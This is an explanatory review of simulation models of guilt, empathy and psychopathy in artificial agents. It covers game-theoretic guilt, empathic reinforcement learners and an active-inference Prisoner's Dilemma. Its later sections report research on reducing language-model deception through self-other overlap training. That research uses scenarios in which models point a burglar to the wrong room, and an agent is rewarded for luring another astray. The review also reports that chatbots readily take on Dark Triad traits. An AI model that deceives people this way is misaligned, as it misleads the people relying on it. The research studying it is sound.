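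Two of the six types in this population are unemotional. One always cooperates and the other always defects. The other four all begin by defecting and can feel guilty about it. Two of them switch to cooperation once they feel guilty, and two keep defecting and bearing the cost of guilt. Each pair has a social and a non-social member. The researchers label these four types with D for the first defection, G for guilt, a third letter for what the agent does afterwards, and a fourth for social or non-social.

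| Type | Conduct | When it pays for guilt | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unemotional cooperator** | Always cooperates | Never | C |
| **Unemotional defector** | Always defects | Never | D |
| **Non-social reformer** | Defects once, then cooperates | After its one defection | DGCN |
| **Social reformer** | Defects once, then cooperates if its partner cooperated or showed guilt | After its one defection, on the same condition | DGCS |
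| **Non-social non-reformer** | Always defects | After every defection | DGDN |
| **Social non-reformer** | Always defects | After every defection, if its partner cooperated or showed guilt | DGDS |

### When social guilt does better than defection

Agents in the model change type by imitation or, occasionally, at random, without reasoning about which type to be. An agent compares its average points per round with another agent's and copies that agent's type with a probability of 50% if the two scores are equal and 73% if the other agent's score is one point higher.

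The researchers compare two types by asking which earns more when an agent is equally likely to meet either. The type that earns more is called risk-dominant. In a large population, a single risk-dominant newcomer is more likely to take over from the other type than the other way around.

Consider social reformers and unemotional defectors. When two social reformers meet, both defect in the first round and get nothing. Each pays γ<sub>s</sub> to check on the other, sees guilt, and pays γ. They then cooperate for the remaining rounds, so each ends with

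(Ω − 1)(*b* − *c*) − γ − γ<sub>s</sub>.

When a social reformer meets an unemotional defector, it sees no guilt and keeps defecting. Neither gets anything from the game, but the reformer pays for checking in every round and ends with −Ωγ<sub>s</sub>. The defector gets zero from social reformers and from other defectors alike. Social guilt therefore wins if the reformer's two totals add up to more than zero, which gives

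γ + (Ω + 1)γ<sub>s</sub> < (Ω − 1)(*b* − *c*).

In the example, the right-hand side is 9, so the guilt cost must be below 7.9 if checking costs 0.1, and below 3.5 if checking costs 0.5. If checking costs 1, the second term alone is 11, so social guilt loses even if the guilt cost is zero.

Checking has such a large effect because the reformer loses γ<sub>s</sub> repeatedly throughout a match with a defector. If the agent stopped checking once it had seen a partner defect without guilt, it would lose γ<sub>s</sub> only once per match. The condition would then be γ + 2γ<sub>s</sub> < 9, and social guilt could win even with γ<sub>s</sub> at 1, as long as γ stayed below 7. The result that a high γ<sub>s</sub> rules out social guilt therefore depends partly on the assumption that the agent doesn't remember what it has already found out.

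Guilt can also cost too little. A non-reformer shows guilt, so a social reformer cooperates with it from the second round on and gets exploited. The non-reformer's only disadvantage is that it pays γ ten times and the reformer pays once. Social reformers beat social non-reformers if γ + γ<sub>s</sub> > *c*, and they beat non-social non-reformers if

γ > *c* + γ<sub>s</sub>/(Ω − 1).

Roughly, the guilt cost of defecting has to exceed the cost of cooperating. The guilt cost has to lie between about 1.01 and 7.9 when γ<sub>s</sub> is 0.1, and between about 1.06 and 3.5 when γ<sub>s</sub> is 0.5. Once γ<sub>s</sub> reaches 0.72, no guilt cost satisfies both limits.

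Han and Pereira, in *Evolutionary Machine Ethics*, report a similar minimum cost for apologies. In their models of agreements between agents, an apology promotes cooperation only if it costs more than cooperating. If it costs less, agents that keep defecting and apologising take over. Unlike the guilt cost, which benefits nobody, these apologies compensate the victim.

### The cycle back to defection

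Social reformers don't stay dominant, even though they beat every kind of defector. The table shows each agent's total points per match when γ is 2 and γ<sub>s</sub> is 0.1.

| Agent | Against unemotional cooperator | Against unemotional defector | Against social reformer | Against non-social reformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unemotional cooperator** | 10 | −10 | 8 | 8 |
| **Unemotional defector** | 20 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
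| **Social reformer** | 8.9 | −1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| **Non-social reformer** | 9 | −11 | 7 | 7 |

In a population of social reformers, a non-social reformer gets 7 points per match while the others get 6.9, because it doesn't lose points by checking partners who don't need to be checked. Non-social guilt can therefore spread until it replaces social guilt. A single unemotional defector then gets 18 points from each partner, and the population turns to defection. Social reformers can now return, since defectors gain nothing from them and the reformers do well with each other.

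Defectors can also invade after unemotional cooperators replace social reformers. An unemotional cooperator gets 8 points from a social reformer, more than social reformers get from one another, and 10 from another unemotional cooperator. Unemotional cooperators replace social reformers whenever γ + γ<sub>s</sub> is greater than *c*. Social reformers beat social non-reformers under the same condition, so no guilt cost lets them beat both. Once unemotional cooperators have taken over, defectors get 20 points from each of them. This resembles Danielson's worry that unconditional cooperators make a population easy to invade.

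These routes help explain why guilt did well over a much smaller range of guilt costs than the pairwise limits allow. In the 2017 simulations, where checking was free, social reformers were the most common type for guilt costs of roughly 1.0 to 1.5 when *b* was 2, and 1.0 to 5.0 when *b* was 4. The corresponding pairwise upper limits were 9 and 27.

### Lattices and scale-free networks

In a well-mixed population of 100 agents, where any agent could meet any other, Cimpeanu and colleagues found that social guilt did best when the cost of checking was low and the guilt cost γ was close to *c*. At higher guilt costs, unemotional defectors became dominant. Non-social guilt never became established.

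They then placed 900 agents on a square lattice, where each agent played and copied only its four neighbours. With *b* at 2 and a checking cost of 0 or 0.1, social reformers dominated for guilt costs from about 1 to 8. With *b* at 4, unemotional cooperators dominated over a wide range of both costs, and social reformers dominated only when the guilt cost was high. Some non-social reformers survived at intermediate guilt costs if the checking cost was above zero.

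The third setting was a scale-free network of 1,000 agents, in which most agents have few connections and a handful have very many. The researchers built these networks by adding agents one at a time, with each newcomer more likely to connect to agents that already had many connections. Agents again had four neighbours on average. With *b* at 2, the results were similar to those on the lattice. With *b* at 4, cooperation was higher than on the lattice, and non-social guilt became common across the whole range of costs.

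The table above helps explain how clustering protects agents that don't check. Suppose a block of non-social reformers borders a block of defectors. A reformer on the edge has three neighbours of its own type and one defector, so it gets 3 × 7 − 11 = 10 points. The defector facing it exploits one neighbour and gets 18, so the reformer is more likely to copy the defector than the other way round. If social reformers occupy the edge instead, each gets 3 × 6.9 − 1 = 19.7 points and the defector facing it gets nothing. Social reformers on the edge can therefore protect the non-social ones behind them, which lose no points to checking because the social reformers do it for them.

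Hubs also protect non-social reformers. A reformer with twenty neighbours of its own type gets 140 points, and less connected neighbours tend to copy it. A defector in the same position would get 360 at first, but it would run out of agents to exploit as its neighbours copied it. Cimpeanu and colleagues cite earlier work in which cooperators clustered around hubs in this way without guilt. They plot the cooperation that the network produces by itself as a baseline, and only cooperation above it is evidence that guilt helps.

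Besides who meets whom, the well-mixed and network settings also differ in population size. Agents in the well-mixed setting compare average scores, while those on networks compare scores summed over all their neighbours, which makes differences larger and copying less random. The network runs start with equal numbers of all six types, whereas the well-mixed calculation follows at most two types at a time. Clustering probably explains much of the result, but a well-mixed simulation with the same population size, scoring and starting mix would show how much.

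### Good conduct without guilt, and guilt without good conduct

In the model, agents that feel guilt don't always behave better than agents that don't. The unemotional cooperator never harms anyone, while every guilt-prone agent starts by defecting, even against a partner that cooperates. Guilt lowers the non-reformers' payoff after each defection, but they keep defecting. They are amoral by the definition used so far, because their guilt has no effect on what they choose. The social reformer is a better candidate for a moral agent, since its guilt is tied to a change in its behavior. Unlike Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, it also stops exploiting unconditional cooperators after the first round.

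Whether the unemotional cooperator is moral depends on what "moral" means. Its conduct is the best in the population, but it is programmed always to cooperate and doesn't weigh any reasons for doing so. The model can therefore show that good conduct doesn't require a guilt variable, at least in a game this simple, but not that an agent could respond to moral considerations without one.

The 2017 model also contained a guilt-prone cooperator, but it behaved exactly like the unemotional one because it never did anything to feel guilty about. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023) dropped this type from *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, an earlier version of the 2025 paper, because their agents never defect by mistake. If agents sometimes defected by accident, the two types would differ, and a model could test whether guilt helps to repair the relationship. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution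 of Moral Psychology* (2019) studies this question with a model in which players make mistakes and can apologise for them.

Pereira and colleagues note that people also avoid doing wrong because they expect to feel guilty, but the agents in their model don't form expectations. The reformer's first defection and later reform are both part of its type.

Testing what guilt adds would require an agent that responds to its partner's conduct but loses no points to guilt. Tit-for-Tat is the obvious choice, but neither model includes it. With the numbers in the example, two Tit-for-Tat players get 10 points each. Against an unemotional defector, Tit-for-Tat loses 1 point and the defector gets 2, so Tit-for-Tat passes the risk-dominance test by 9 to 2. It would also beat social reformers by 19 to 13.8, if they keep cooperating after they reform. Like Danielson's conditional cooperator, Tit-for-Tat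 could let unconditional cooperators spread, but it can refuse to cooperate with defectors without feeling guilt.

In the model, guilt lets two agents that have both just defected recognise each other as willing to cooperate. Showing guilt lowers an agent's score, which keeps the signal honest up to a point, because an agent that goes on defecting loses points each time. But the model assumes that no agent can show guilt without losing points. A faker that could do so and always defected would get 18 points from every social reformer, which would lose 11.1, and the faker would easily take over. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* describes this danger in the case of apologies, where fakers can keep saying sorry and defecting as long as others forgive them. Frank's theory offers some reason to think that people find guilt hard to fake, but a program can print an apology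 without deducting anything from its score.

Guilty agents can also score poorly even when they cooperate often. With γ at 7.5 and γ<sub>s</sub> at 0.1, social reformers still beat defectors, and when two of them play each other, they cooperate in nine rounds out of ten. Each ends the match with 1.4 points, compared with 10 for an unemotional cooperator playing another.

*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) suggests that designers might include guilt in future artificial moral agents to align their behaviour with human expectations. The model gives this some support if the agents copy the most successful type and cannot fake guilt. A designer who controls every agent could make them all cooperate and avoid the guilt cost.

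The modellers don't claim that their agents feel anything. Pereira and colleagues treat emotions as strategies without a body or any "subjective quale" (felt quality). Han and Pereira call such software emotions heuristics and defend this on functionalist grounds, arguing that guilt can play its role in a population whatever the agents are made of. That role consists of a deduction from the agent's points and a rule for changing its conduct, so renaming the variable "fine" would not change any of the results.

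### Lorini's definition of guilt

Emiliano Lorini, a logician in Toulouse, and several colleagues have used a different definition, in which guilt enters into the agent's choice. Gaudou, Lorini and Mayor (2013), in *Moral Guilt*, give each outcome of a game a degree of ideality, meaning how well it fits the agent's moral values. An agent's guilt depends on how far the actual outcome falls short of the best one it could have brought about, given what the others did. In the notation of Lorini (2017), in *A Formal Theory of Moral Agents*, the agent's guilt is

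κ × (best ideality it could have achieved − actual ideality),

where κ is its sensitivity to the moral norm. The agent subtracts this amount from its own points and chooses the action with the highest expected result. If κ is zero, the agent cares only about its own points.

Gaudou and colleagues compare two standards of ideality. One, from the economist John Harsanyi, is the sum of everyone's points. The other, from the philosopher John Rawls, is the worst-off agent's points. Their Prisoner's Dilemma gives 3, 2, 1 or 0 points, adding one point to each outcome of the donation game from the example. When κ is 1, the agent's guilt is as follows:

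| Partner | Agent | Agent's points | Guilt by Harsanyi's standard | Guilt by Rawls's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 | 0 |

By Harsanyi's standard, defecting brings one extra point and one unit of guilt, whatever the partner does. An agent with κ above 1 therefore always cooperates, and one with κ below 1 always defects. By Rawls's standard, the choice depends on what the agent expects. If it thinks its partner will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* − κ(1 − *p*) and defecting is worth (3 − 2κ)*p* + (1 − *p*). Cooperating is better if

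*p* > (1 + κ)/(3κ).

An agent with κ at 1 cooperates if it thinks its partner is more than two thirds likely to cooperate. With κ at 5, that probability needs to be above 40%. If κ is below one half, the agent always defects.

The simulation paired 101 agents at random over 5,000 steps, with sensitivities ranging from 0 to 10 in increments of 0.1. After a blind first move, each agent expected its partner to cooperate as often as that partner had in their earlier games. Sensitive agents did worse under Harsanyi's standard, because insensitive ones exploited them in every round, but under Rawls's standard the more sensitive agents earned more on average.

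This comparison is cleaner than the one between the six types because the agents differ only in how much weight they give to a moral standard. The amoral agent at κ = 0 is still short-sighted, like Bazzan and colleagues' egoists, because it doesn't foresee that its partner will learn from its defections.

Gaudou and colleagues compare agents only by their points from the game, so guilt changes what an agent does but isn't deducted from its score. In the models by Pereira, Han and their colleagues, guilt lowers an agent's score, but the agent never uses it in a calculation. Under Lorini's definition, an agent can also avoid guilt by behaving well from the start, so two sensitive agents that cooperate in every round never feel any.

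Despite these differences, both lines of work find that guilt survives when it does not leave the agent open to exploitation. Guilt that ignores the partner's conduct, as in non-social guilt and Harsanyi's standard, does leave the agent open to it. Social guilt avoids this by checking the partner's conduct. Rawls's standard also avoids it, because an agent that cooperates with a defector feels guilty about making the worst-off player, itself, even worse off.

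None of the agents in Gaudou and colleagues' simulations reproduced or copied another, although the paper concluded that Rawlsian values emerge from an evolutionary point of view. Lorini and Mühlenbernd (2018) later added evolution to the model. They found that high sensitivity to the Rawlsian norm benefits agents in the long run if they have time to settle into mutual cooperation, and that sensitivity and cooperation can evolve together in a population that starts with only defectors.

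An agent that feels bad about being exploited may not be feeling guilt at all. Its aversion looks more like a dislike of unfair outcomes, which experiments with people suggest is easy to confuse with guilt. In *Guilt and Fairness*, Stringhi (2026) tested people in a game where one player decides whether to trust another, who can then reward or abuse that trust. Doubling what the trusting player had at the start roughly halved the rate of prosocial behaviour. This fits an aversion to ending up with less than the trusting player better than it fits guilt about letting that player down.

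## Empathy as a link between agents, and agents that lack it

Guilt depends on an agent's own conduct, but another agent's trouble may affect an empathic agent that had no part in causing it. Empathy could therefore give an agent a reason to help others as well as a reason not to harm them.

Designers can also give a machine cognitive empathy without affective empathy. In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue that current approaches do roughly this by concentrating on how machines read emotions or perform sympathy, and that this focus promotes sociopathic behaviour. As a remedy, they propose a machine that is itself vulnerable and fully empathic.

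Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* explains what vulnerability would involve. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, a co-author of the proposal, suggested with Kingson Man in 2019 that a machine could treat certain internal variables as its health and try to keep them in balance, much like the robots that Balkenius and colleagues imagined. Damasio adds that the machine must act as if harm and benefit to others were happening to itself. Otherwise, a vulnerable machine would have a stake only in its own survival, as the program that empties the food store already does.

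The proposal relies partly on comparing machines to psychopaths, so it shares the weaknesses of that comparison. It may also carry a moral risk. *Artificial consciousness* cites a call for a moratorium on research into artificial consciousness until 2050, because a conscious machine might suffer. But researchers can test how shared states affect an agent's conduct without settling whether the agent feels them.

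### Sharing food with a hungry partner

*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) describes such a test with reinforcement learning agents that must maintain their own energy. The design comes from experiments with capuchin monkeys, which share food through a mesh when only one of them can reach it. In the simulation, one agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, can only wait. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. A High agent has a 10% chance of dropping to Low at each step, and a Low agent stays Low until it gets food. At each step, the Possessor chooses between eating and passing food to the Partner. An episode lasts 2,000 steps but ends early if either agent goes ten steps with low energy.

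The Possessor's reward depends on its drive *D*, which measures how far it is from a desirable state. The drive is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, when its energy is High, and −ln 0.05, or about 3.00, when it is Low. The reward after each step is proportional to the reduction in drive,

*D*<sub>before</sub> − *D*<sub>after</sub>,

so the agent gains by recovering and loses by running down. In two of the four conditions, Yoshida and Man replaced the Possessor's own drive with a coupled one:

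*D* = *D*<sub>possessor</sub> + 0.5 × *D*<sub>partner</sub>.

| Condition | Possessor sees Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passed food often, needed or not |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Passed food mainly when the Partner was Low |

The researchers trained 20 agents in each condition, with the same learning method and almost the same network. The Cognitive and Full agents have one extra input for the Partner's energy. The None and Affective agents therefore differ only in their reward, as do the Cognitive and Full agents, so this is one of the cleanest comparisons between amoral and moral agents. Episodes stayed short unless the drives were coupled. The Affective agents kept their Partners alive by supplying more food than they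 needed.

Two further environments made helping harder. One is a row of five cells with the Partner at the left end and the food at the right, so the Possessor has to fetch food and carry it over. Each agent's energy now varies continuously, falling by 0.003 units per step and rising by 0.1 with each piece of food. Being too full also counts as a deviation. The Affective agents fed their Partners at many different energy levels, so the Partners' drive varied widely.

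In the last environment, both agents can move around a field and collect, eat or share food. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 cannot move and will starve unless the other brings it food. Random accidents can also immobilise an agent that has been eating well. Yoshida and Man again saw no helping in the None and Cognitive conditions. With coupled drives, an agent collected food, returned to its partner and fed it until it could move again.

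### How far the reward decides the result

Yoshida and Man point out that a Possessor concerned only with its own energy always does best by eating. We can check the coupled case in the same way, assuming that an agent that gets food ends the step High. The table shows how much each action is expected to reduce the Possessor's drive after one step, compared with nobody getting the food.

| Possessor | Partner | Eating | Passing, drives coupled | Passing, drives separate |
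|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.29 | 1.47 | 0 |
| High | High | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Low | Low | 2.94 | 1.47 | 0 |
| Low | High | 2.94 | 0.15 | 0 |

With coupled drives, the Possessor should pass food when it is High and the Partner is Low, and eat otherwise. The Full agents learned roughly this policy. With separate drives, passing never gives the Possessor any reward, whether or not it can see that the Partner is hungry. The main result therefore follows from the reward, and the simulation mostly confirms that the agents can learn the rewarded behaviour. Learning it is less trivial in the open field, where helping takes a long sequence of moves.

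The selfish agents fail to share partly because they are rewarded only for improvement. A Possessor that stays High can gain no more reward, so it loses nothing when its Partner starves and the episode ends for both. If it had received a point for every step it survived, even an amoral Possessor would have had a good reason to feed its Partner. In the field, agents had little reason to help now in order to get help later, because an agent has an accident only about once in 2,000 steps and the learning method counts a reward 500 steps away at less than 1% of an immediate one.

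It is also doubtful whether the coupling amounts to affective empathy, because when the Partner goes hungry, the Possessor's energy doesn't change. Only the number the Possessor tries to reduce goes up. The moral food-store program's deduction for the other program's shutdown works the same way. A more literal coupling would drain the Possessor's own energy, so in the field, a starving agent could immobilise the only agent able to rescue it.

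### Taking the other agent's place

Yoshida and Man's agents get the Partner's actual state as part of their reward. A household robot has no such access to a cat's state. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) has the robot use its own experience to estimate the cat's interests, by working out how good it would be for the robot to be in the cat's position.

The robot learns two sets of estimates. The first is the ordinary kind, which covers only its own reward. To learn the second, the program takes the situation after each action, swaps the positions of the robot and the other agent, and looks up how good the swapped situation would be by the first set of estimates. It then combines the two values as

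β × (value for the robot) + (1 − β) × (value of the other agent's place),

where β is the selfishness parameter. The robot chooses its actions by this combined value. With β at 1 it is an ordinary, amoral learner, and with β at 0 it considers only what it takes to be the other agent's reward.

In the first experiment, the robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. The robot gets one point for each step it survives, up to 500. When they collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. The episode ends if the robot is harmed, while a harmed cat leaves the room. The selfish robot harmed the cat most often and was also the fastest to learn to survive, because harming the cat removed the only danger in the room. Less selfish robots learned more slowly and did worse at surviving, but eventually found ways to stay safe without harming the cat.

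The second experiment has nine batteries and a human who moves at random. An agent gets 1 point for the first battery it collects, 0.9 for the second, 0.8 for the third, and so on. If the robot takes all nine, it gets 5.4 points and the human gets none. If the robot takes five and the human takes four, they get 4.0 and 3.4, so sharing also produces a larger total. Bussmann and colleagues measured equality as twice the smaller score divided by the sum of the scores, which gives 0 for the first division and 0.92 for the second. Equality was highest with β at 0.5. With β at 0.25, the robot got fewer batteries than the human.

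These results are averages over only five training runs per setting. A conventional robot that lost 100 points for harming the cat also learned to avoid harm, so empathy was not the only solution. The advantage of empathy is that nobody has to list the harms beforehand. The empathic robot learns that a collision is bad for the cat because collisions are bad for the robot itself. It presumably wouldn't learn this if the cat could never hurt it, which gives some support to the idea that a machine must be vulnerable to care about harm to others.

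The method also assumes that others want what the robot wants. Bussmann and colleagues note that a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, but doing the same would be bad for a cat. They hand-coded the procedure for swapping places, and it uses the cat's position even when the robot cannot see the cat. A robot outside the simulation would have to work all this out for itself, and could harm others if it guessed wrong about what they need.

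### Predicting a partner without caring about it

In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) separate prediction from concern in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Active inference is a theory of cognition and behaviour in which agents act to bring about the outcomes they prefer and to reduce their uncertainty. Agents compare actions by their expected free energy, where lower is better. In these simulations, expected free energy is the negative of the expected points, and some agents also get a bonus for learning about their partner.

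Each agent combines the expected free energy *G* for itself and for its partner as

*G* = (1 − λ)*G*<sub>self</sub> + λ*G*<sub>other</sub>.

The weight λ runs from 0 for a purely selfish agent to 1 for one that considers only its partner. The researchers describe λ as empathic concern, a desire to promote another's welfare, and distinguish this from reading the other's emotions and from sharing them. Yoshida and Man's coupled drive also seems closer to concern in this sense.

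With the usual points of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one can work out how much concern cooperation requires. Against a partner that cooperates, cooperating costs the agent 2 points and gives the partner 3. Against a partner that defects, it costs the agent 1 point and gives the partner 4. If the agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is better when

λ > (1 + *p*)/5.

The agent therefore needs a λ above 0.4 to cooperate with a partner who is certain to cooperate, but only above 0.2 if the partner is certain to defect. The threshold is lower with a defector because the agent gives up less of its own payoff by cooperating and adds more to its partner's.

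In simulations of 100 rounds, pairs of agents with the same λ cooperated with each other in 20% of rounds when λ was 0.3, 53% at 0.4, 83% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.7. The change is gradual because the agents choose with some randomness. Albarracin and colleagues then compared three types of agent, running each pairing 25 times. The self-interested type had a λ of 0 and predicted its partner in a fixed way. The predictive type also had a λ of 0, but learned about its partner's dispositions during play. The empathic type learned in the same way, but had a λ of 0.6.

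| Pairing | Rounds of mutual cooperation |
|---|---|
| Two self-interested agents | 0% |
| Two predictive agents | 0% |
| Two empathic agents | 95% |

The predictive and empathic agents differ only in λ, so concern clearly explains why they behave differently here. But all these agents consider only the current round, where even a perfect prediction could not make a selfish agent cooperate. The amoral agents are short-sighted in the same way as Bazzan and colleagues' egoists.

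A selfish agent that looks two rounds ahead should behave differently toward Tit-for-Tat. Suppose Tit-for-Tat is about to cooperate. Defecting in both rounds would earn 5 + 1 = 6 points, while cooperating now and defecting in the next round would earn 3 + 5 = 8. The agent therefore cooperates. In the next round, it makes the same calculation and cooperates again, so it never carries out its plan to defect.

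Albarracin and colleagues tested planning with λ at 0.3. Planning two rounds ahead instead of one raised the agent's cooperation with Tit-for-Tat from 47% to 95%. When two agents with the same λ played each other, longer planning slightly reduced cooperation, because neither responded much to what the other had just done. They conclude that planning magnifies whatever the agent predicts about its partner. So their claim that prediction cannot replace concern holds for agents that don't plan, or whose partners don't reciprocate.

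The empathic agents were easy to exploit. Against either selfish type, they kept cooperating and fell behind by 4.99 points per round, almost the largest possible gap. In another test, an empathic agent predicted a constant defector's moves almost perfectly but cooperated anyway, earning nothing while the defector earned 5 points every round. The researchers suggest letting λ depend on how much concern the partner seems to have, rather like the check that protects social guilt.

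They also tried giving agents a negative weight on their partner's points. Such an agent is spiteful, and would count as immoral in the sense used for simulations. Spiteful pairs defected together in 100% of rounds, and purely selfish pairs in 99.9%. The Prisoner's Dilemma can hardly separate an amoral agent from an immoral one, because defecting both benefits the agent and hurts its partner. A game in which an agent has to give up points to hurt its partner would separate them.

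### Overlapping representations of self and other

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) apply an idea about empathy to language models, which have no energy to regulate. They cite studies in which people who had performed acts of extreme altruism showed more similar brain activity for their own and others' distress, while people with psychopathic traits showed less overlap. They therefore trained models to process statements about themselves and others more similarly, hoping to make the models less deceptive.

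The training uses pairs of prompts. One tells the model that it intends to steal an object and asks which room it would recommend to itself. The other is the same except that a burglar named Bob intends to steal the object, and the model has to recommend a room to him. Training reduces the average squared difference between the activity that the two prompts produce in one layer of the network, without marking any answer as right or wrong.

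The test gives the model the role of a thief who knows that one room contains a cheap object and another an expensive one. The thief wants to steal the expensive object, and so does Bob, who asks where it is. Carauleanu and colleagues count the answer as deceptive if the model points Bob to the cheap object. They trained each model five times and tested each version on 250 variations of the scenario.

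| Model | Deceptive before training | Deceptive when asked to be honest | Deceptive after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion parameters | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

General ability, measured by a standard set of conversational tasks, fell slightly in the two larger models and stayed about the same in the smallest. The larger models also became honest in two new scenarios, a treasure hunt and an escape room. The smallest model's rate of deceptive answers fell from 98.8% to 59.2% in the escape room but barely changed in the treasure hunt, where it remained at 99.7%. To check that the models could still tell themselves apart from Bob, the researchers asked them where Bob would think an object was after he and the model had seen it in different places. The two smaller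 models always answered correctly, and the largest did so 95% of the time.

The effect on deception is large, but it may have little to do with empathy. A model that recommends a room to itself should pick the one with the object it wants. If training makes it process a recommendation to Bob in the same way, it will send him to that room too. That answer is honest, but the model can give it without giving any weight to Bob's welfare or that of the object's owner. The evidence that greater overlap caused the change is also mixed. In Gemma, the researchers found no increase in overlap in the part of the network they measured first, only in the attention layers they measured later. Training on pairs that differ in some other way, such as the burglar's name, would help show whether the distinction between self and other matters.

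A second experiment raises a similar doubt. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, and a red agent that doesn't know follows it. Carauleanu and colleagues first rewarded the blue agent for luring the red one to the wrong landmark. They then added overlap training but kept this reward, and the blue agent's behaviour moved close to that of an agent with no incentive to deceive.

Here "self" means the blue agent's network activity when the red agent is out of range, and "other" means its activity when the program places the red agent nearby. Making the two similar teaches the blue agent to act as if the red agent weren't there, so it heads straight for the goal, which is also the honest behavior. Given enough episodes, the researchers could also tell honest agents from deceptive ones with 100% accuracy by the overlap between self and other. But the honest agent had no reason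 to respond to the red one, and an agent that changed course to rescue the red agent might well have low overlap too. To distinguish concern from indifference, the experiment would need a task in which the blue agent has to notice the red agent to help it.

### Emotion concepts inside a language model

Other researchers look for emotions that a language model has already acquired from its training. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) assesses work by the AI company Anthropic on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found 171 internal representations of emotion concepts, such as curiosity, frustration and desperation. These representations follow the emotional tone of a conversation and affect what the model writes. Anthropic calls them functional emotions but does not claim that the model feels anything.

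*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* finds only partial support for this description. The representations in Claude are consistent and discrete, unlike the variable brain patterns of human emotions. Emotions in living things also reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, while the representations in Claude alter its output without doing so. These differences matter less for comparing moral and amoral agents, because a representation could change how a model treats others without working like a human emotion.

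The causal influence is more useful for that comparison. Researchers can strengthen or weaken one representation while keeping the model, its instructions and the situation the same, and count how often the model chooses a harmful action. If strengthening a representation of desperation made a model cheat more often, this would not make desperation a moral emotion, since a desperate person may also cheat while caring just as much about the victim as before. Evidence about moral motivation would have to come from representations of social emotions such as sympathy or guilt, and from cases where helping someone conflicts with the model's task. A representation of sympathy might also only reflect that the conversation is about sympathy, so researchers would need to check that it affects the model's actions as well as its tone.

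### Agents made amoral by taking emotions away

Most of these experiments start with a selfish agent and add concern for others. In *A Computational Analysis of Psychopathy Based on a Network-Oriented Modeling Approach*, van Dijk and Treur (2019) instead model an ordinary person's decision and then suppress the emotions that restrain it.

In their scenario, someone leaves a wallet behind in a waiting room, and another person can take it while others are present. The model is a small network of states, each with an activation between 0 and 1. Seeing the wallet prompts the agent to prepare to grab it. This preparation activates an expectation of gain, which strengthens it, and empathy and fear, which weaken it. Two regulating states can suppress empathy and fear. At each step, every state moves part of the way toward a level that depends on the states connected to it,

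new activation = old activation + 0.2 × (target − old activation) × Δ*t*,

where Δ*t* is the length of the step. For most states, the target rises steeply once the combined input passes a threshold.

The ordinary and psychopathic versions have the same states and connections but different settings. The table lists these differences.

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Psychopathic agent |
|---|---|---|
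| Threshold for empathy | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Threshold for fear | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Threshold for regulating empathy | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Effect of gain on preparing to grab | 1 | 2 |
| Effect of gain on regulating empathy | −0.1 | 1 |
| Effect of empathy on its regulation | 1 | 0.2 |
| Effect of fear on its regulation | 1 | 0.8 |
| Effect of the surroundings on regulating fear | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In the ordinary agent, empathy rises above 0.9, preparation never gets much above 0.1, and the agent leaves the wallet alone. In the psychopathic agent, the regulating states suppress empathy and fear, and the agent takes the wallet. Van Dijk and Treur chose the settings to produce the pattern they expected and did not compare the results with numerical data from people. The simulation therefore shows that their explanation is coherent but cannot confirm that it is true.

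Changing so much at once also makes it hard to tell which change matters. The input to preparation is

1 + (effect of gain × gain) − empathy − fear,

and the threshold is 1.1. If empathy and fear are both zero, the sight of the wallet alone supplies an input of 1, enough to raise preparation to about 0.18. The expected gain then rises with it and pushes the input past the threshold, even with the ordinary agent's setting for gain. The psychopathic agent's doubled interest in gain is therefore unnecessary once both emotions have gone.

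Either emotion could also be enough to prevent the theft. If empathy stays at 0.9 and fear is zero, the input is only slightly above 0.1, and the same is true if the values are swapped. The ordinary agent might leave the wallet out of concern for the owner or fear of being seen, and an agent moved only by that fear would be amoral by the definition used so far. Suppressing one emotion at a time, with the effect of gain held constant, would separate their effects. This test would still leave out impulse control and learning from punishment.

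Researchers can also ask a chatbot to take on such a personality. Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student in psychology at the University of Southern California, told Crable that chatbots readily adopt the "Dark Triad" traits of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and often go further than prompted. Strongly prosocial prompts made them roughly neutral. But a Dark Triad prompt adds antisocial traits rather than removing concern for others, so the result may be closer to an immoral agent than an amoral one.

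Psychopathic traits may also affect a population differently from how they affect a single decision. Testori (2019), in *Cooperation and psychopathy*, first studied people playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In one experiment, people who scored high on disinhibition cooperated somewhat less. In another, cooperation declined more over time among people high in fearless dominance. Emotional expressions on the opponent's face had no effect on cooperation in that experiment, unlike those of the virtual human that de Melo and colleagues tested. In a group experiment, people cooperated less when their group had more members with strong psychopathic traits, whatever their own scores.

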